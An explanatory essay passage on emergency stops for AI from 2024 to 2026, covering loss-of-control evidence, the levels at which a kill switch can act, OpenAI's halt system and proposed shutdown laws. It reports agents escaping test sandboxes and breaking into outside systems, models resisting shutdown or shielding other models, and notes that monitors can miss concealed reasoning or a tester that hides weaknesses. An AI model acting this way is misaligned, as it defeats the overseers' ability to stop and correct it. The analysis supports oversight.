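In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports it but has serious limitations. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. They also thought their selection probably favoured striking positive findings, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

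The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and developers have since replaced nearly all the models in these experiments. The o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 models that Palisade tested are several releases old, and so are the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 models that protected other models. Even Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Biyani and colleagues tested in 2026, now have stronger successors: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Newer models may accept shutdown more readily, as GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6 seemed to, but the tests differ too much to establish a trend.

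Uuk and colleagues argue that researchers may never be able to responsibly get realistic evidence about the most dangerous behaviour. The most convincing test would give a very capable model a real opportunity to prevent its own shutdown, and nobody should run that test without another reliable way to stop the model.

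## 2024–2026: emergency stops for deployed AI

An operator can stop a model without its cooperation. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which does nothing until software loads it onto chips and runs it, so whoever controls the chips, the electricity or the software can stop it. This is simplest for a model that people use over the internet, because it runs in data centres whose owners are easy to identify.

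Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort the possible stops into levels, from the hardware up to the software that lets a model act. Each level has an owner with the technical means to carry out a stop, and this may not be the model's developer. The owner can act narrowly, for example by disconnecting one chip, or broadly, by disconnecting a whole data centre. For a typical commercial service, the levels look roughly like this:

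| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop and what it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a large group of chips, which ends every job on them |
| Data centre | The cloud company or developer that runs it | Cut power to a few machines | Cut power to the building, including other customers' work |
| Network | Internet providers and cloud companies | Block one address | Cut off many addresses, including ordinary users |
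| Model access | The developer, or a cloud company reselling the model | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from every customer |
| Agent software | The business or person running the agent | Stop one agent and cancel its passwords | Disable the program for everyone who uses it |

A narrow stop does less collateral damage but requires more information. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can suspend the account or block the address it connects from. If an agent has escaped from a test without its owner noticing, nobody may know which machines it is using, and several companies may have to act together. Feldgoise and colleagues argue that whoever orders a stop has to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would end it, and who controls that measure and how to reach them. Somebody must also check that the stop worked.

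Reactor designers answer these questions before the plant starts up, and the operator has a single button. With AI, some of the answers depend on the incident, so people would have to work them out during it.

The levels are diverse, since cutting the power does not depend on the software that manages customer accounts, but they may not be independent. A developer that runs its own data centres might control its chips, network and customer accounts through the same administrative system. An intruder or AI agent with control of that system could disable several stops at once.

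### What a stop cannot reach

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The developer can close its own service, but it has no connection to the downloaded copies. The same is true of stolen weights and weights that a model has copied to another server. California officials admitted in a November 2026 report that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to the article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

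An emergency stop also cannot undo what an agent has already done. If the agent has sent a payment, deleted a customer's files or started a program on a rented server, switching off the model prevents only further actions. The bank may be able to reverse the payment, and the company may have a backup of the files, but somebody first has to find out what happened. The program on the rented server will keep running until its owner or the hosting company ends it.

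Stopping the model is therefore only part of ending an incident. The agent's owner also has to cancel its passwords, warn the companies it contacted and keep records of its actions. Shutting down the machines too quickly could destroy some of those records.

### OpenAI's halt system

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. By November, California's government had described dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

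OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, according to its August 2026 statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It also kept many other jobs paused until it could move them to more secure environments, starting with those for safety research.

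The company also introduced a time limit. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test immediately.

This rule is partly fail-safe, because a team that cannot decide has to stop. If staff instead paused only once they were sure of a problem, the run would continue during any delay. But the rule takes effect only after an alert. If the monitor misses the problem or breaks down, staff see the same thing they would see during a healthy run, unless the monitor also has to send a regular signal that it is working.

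The monitors depend partly on a model's written reasoning, which does not always accurately explain why the model acts as it does. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described its new arrangements in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the sandbox for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

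Removing the internet connection is probably the most valuable of these changes. It follows Kletz's advice to remove a hazard before adding equipment to control it, and it works even if nobody notices a problem in time. But it suits training much better than deployment, since many customers want agents specifically to use websites and email.

The continual tests resemble the weekly rod tests at a CANDU plant, with the advantage that a capable model may find weaknesses that people would miss. But the tester and the system inside the sandbox may be the same kind of model. If the tester missed a weakness, or deliberately left it out of its report, a similar model might later use it.

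Thirty-five seconds is slow compared with the one second allowed for a CANDU shutdown system, and an agent that issues one command a second could issue 35 more before it stopped. But people and monitors probably cause most of the delay. If OpenAI still uses the time limits from August, up to an hour could pass between detection and the order to halt. Thirty-five seconds is about 1% of an hour, so OpenAI would save far more time by checking alerts faster than by speeding up the switch.

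The figure also measures how fast the system works, not how often it fails. OpenAI would need about 3,000 successful halts in a row, under conditions like those of a real emergency, to show that the system meets the CANDU limit. This is more practical for software than for a reactor, because engineers can halt thousands of small jobs without closing a plant. It is harder to test the system against a model that is trying to keep running.

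### Laws that require a stop

OpenAI could decide for itself when to pause its training. Switching off a product that millions of people pay for would cost it much more, so legislators have begun to ask whether the company alone should make that decision.

| Measure | What it requires or would require | Who could order a stop | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | The ability to shut down a model promptly and completely | A court, if the attorney general sued | Vetoed |
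| EU AI Act (2024) | A stop button or similar procedure in high-risk systems | The person overseeing the system | Law, though the European Commission proposed delaying this requirement |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | The ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down | The U.S. Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| California's recommendations (2026) | A tested shutdown plan | State officials | Not law; legislators have drafted bills |

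SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed to be able to stop the training, the model itself and any modified versions under their control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Companies renting out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down a customer's use of them, so a second company could have stopped a model running on rented computers.

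Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it selected models by cost and size, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. Two years later he ordered a study of much the same idea, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports.

The EU AI Act bases its stop requirement on what a system does, which is the approach Newsom seemed to prefer in 2024. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act sensibly leaves designers to define that state, since it will differ between a recruitment program and a power grid.

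This requirement was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 93 gives the Commission a separate power that is closer to a product recall than an emergency stop. The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

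### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that few companies will reach that threshold (*AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*).

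Covered companies would need to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The rules could also include milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a proportionate response once a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

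- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down the system, or interference with one
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users as far as it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not decide within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Like OpenAI's rule for alerts, this procedure makes the stop the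 default when officials are slow.

Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is about 15 times what it earns from the model each day, but it would be a much weaker threat to the largest developers.

The bill is weaker on reliability. It requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down a system, but it does not itself require them to test it regularly. A technical defect that breaks the rules does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown mechanism could therefore be out of order for a month, plus however long the defect went unnoticed. A CANDU shutdown system is allowed to be out of order for only about 8 hours a year. The department could close part of this gap through the detailed rules that the bill requires it to write and update annually.

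The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. OpenAI also had not released the model, while the bill is about systems that companies offer to others.

The first point has a reasonable answer. The bill defines red-teaming, a form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company's computers has left that environment. The second point is harder to answer. If the law doesn't cover unreleased models, a company could train its most dangerous system with no legal duty to be able to stop it. SB 1047 did not have this gap because it explicitly covered training.

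Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. In late November the bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House proposal by Representative Thomas Kean among recent attempts to require AI kill switches.

### California's second attempt

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order that convened experts to recommend changes to state law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), one proposal they had to consider was a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. The order did not require any company to build one.

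The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom's office summarised the report on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The company would have first responsibility for containing a problem, and the state would step in if the company could not or would not act.

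To issue an emergency order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of an AI model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger has passed. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. The state's emergency services office would investigate afterwards and update its guidance.

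California could use this power against an imminent threat, whereas Lieu's bill would require the federal government to determine that an incident had already occurred. Some of the incidents the bill covers, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor, could occur before anyone was hurt, which narrows the difference. But the bill would not clearly allow a stop if the only warning was evidence that an ordinary-looking model was about to enable a disaster.

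The California plan also puts more emphasis on testing. Al Bayan reports that companies would work with their cloud providers to prepare procedures for shutting down training, agents and access to the model. Independent specialists would periodically test these procedures and check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. A full test would interrupt service to customers, so companies might test most parts separately, as operators of CANDU reactors do.

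The reliability of these tests depends on the testers' independence. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes two proposed remedies. The state would license auditors and could withdraw the licence of any that lost its independence. Officials might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. The weakness of the Soviet nuclear regulator before Chernobyl is a good reason to take this problem seriously.

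None of this is law. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. He also said that four legislators had drafted bills. The new legislature meets on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

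Congress could still limit what California does. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on AI audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting. That might have blocked independent checks of a kill switch even if the switch remained legal. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but she had not published the text by late that month.

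### Objections and replies

The most common practical objection is that a shutdown would harm everyone who depends on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, which may have built a single company's model into their customer service, software and accounting. If a hospital or power company relies on the model, shutting it down could endanger people.

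Both American plans address this by allowing smaller measures first. Suppose, for illustration, that an incident would do $1 billion of damage and that withdrawing a model from every customer would cost $50 million. The withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of the incident is above 5%. If suspending a few accounts would also prevent the incident and would cost $50,000, that is worthwhile at any chance above 1 in 20,000. Officials who can use a narrow stop can therefore act on much weaker evidence and tolerate many more false alarms.

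Lieu's bill also suggests moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version should work if the fault is only in the new one, but it would not help if it had the same fault or ran in a data centre that had lost power. A business that cannot tolerate an interruption needs a backup from a different supplier, or a way to do the work without AI, and should test it before an emergency.

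False alarms are a problem even if each one does little harm. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 jobs a day and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000. Its staff must then handle 10 false alarms a day, and they may start to dismiss alerts too quickly or raise the alert threshold. As with spurious reactor trips, people may disconnect a stop that goes off too often. Officials may also act too late, waiting for certainty because they could be blamed for disrupting a hospital. The licensed auditors in California's plan could help by giving officials technical evidence that does not come from the company.

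Another objection is that attackers could trigger the switch to take down a competitor's service or an enemy's infrastructure. They could also disable it before an attack, as the hackers at the Saudi refinery tried to disable safety controllers. The American plans reduce this danger because officials would send an order to the company instead of controlling a switch directly. Someone who hacked a government office would still have to convince the company's staff that a false order was genuine.

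This protection slows genuine stops, and the company's own switch is still an attractive target for attackers. Digital signatures can help establish who sent an order. Companies could also require two people to approve the broadest stops but let any employee make narrow ones. Requiring a second approval involves the same trade-off between false and missed shutdowns as voting among a reactor's channels.

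DW, the German broadcaster, points out that even a successful Kill Switch Act would rely on the cooperation of private companies. This seems to be a weakness. If a company refused, the government could impose fines and go to court, but the bill does not let it issue orders to the electricity supplier or to a cloud company that only rents out the chips. Those suppliers could act without the developer, so including them would make the legal power less dependent on the company that caused the problem.

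Supporters of the bill answer the cost objections by arguing that a working stop is good for business. One says in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will be able to sell them for higher-stakes uses. TechTarget reports that some companies are already adding similar provisions to their contracts with AI suppliers, which is some evidence of this demand. However, a customer's right to stop its own agent is much narrower than a government power, and the customer has little reason to use it when the harm falls on somebody else.

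### A national or international off switch

All of these laws deal with one company or one system at a time. Some researchers want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI work in general. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict such work internationally. Governments would then use it to halt development of the most advanced AI, without waiting for an incident. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* discusses methods that could support this, such as tracking where AI chips are and monitoring what people use them for.

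Chips are a promising place to apply such a stop. Large training runs need thousands of chips for weeks or months and a great deal of electricity, so they are much easier to find than a copied file. Halting new training would also leave existing services running, so it would disrupt far less than shutting down every deployed model.

It would be much less effective against models that already exist. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and anyone who has downloaded the weights may be able to run it on ordinary rented machines. Better software could reduce the number of chips further. A government trying to stop these copies would need to monitor a growing share of the world's computers, which would be expensive and intrusive, and it could still miss some copies.

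The political difficulties may be greater than the technical ones. No government is likely to halt its own companies if it suspects a rival is continuing in secret, so each would need a way to inspect the others' data centres. The countries would also have to agree who could order a halt and who could end it. Requiring unanimity would let any country block a necessary stop, but a country that could order one alone could use it to damage its rivals' economies.

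California's report also recommends a smaller measure with some of the same purpose. It would give the state authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (Wiblin, 2026), podcast host Rob Wiblin explains that the state could do this by limiting the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. He thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as the summer of 2027 if nothing slows it down, so a cap would need to be in place within three to nine months.

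Wiblin argues that California is well placed to impose such a cap because the leading companies could not move their researchers out of the state in a few months. He is probably right about the short term. Over several years, though, companies could do more of their research elsewhere, and a state cap would not bind developers in China. It would also be easier to evade than a limit on total computing power, because officials would have to distinguish AI research from a company's other uses of the same chips.
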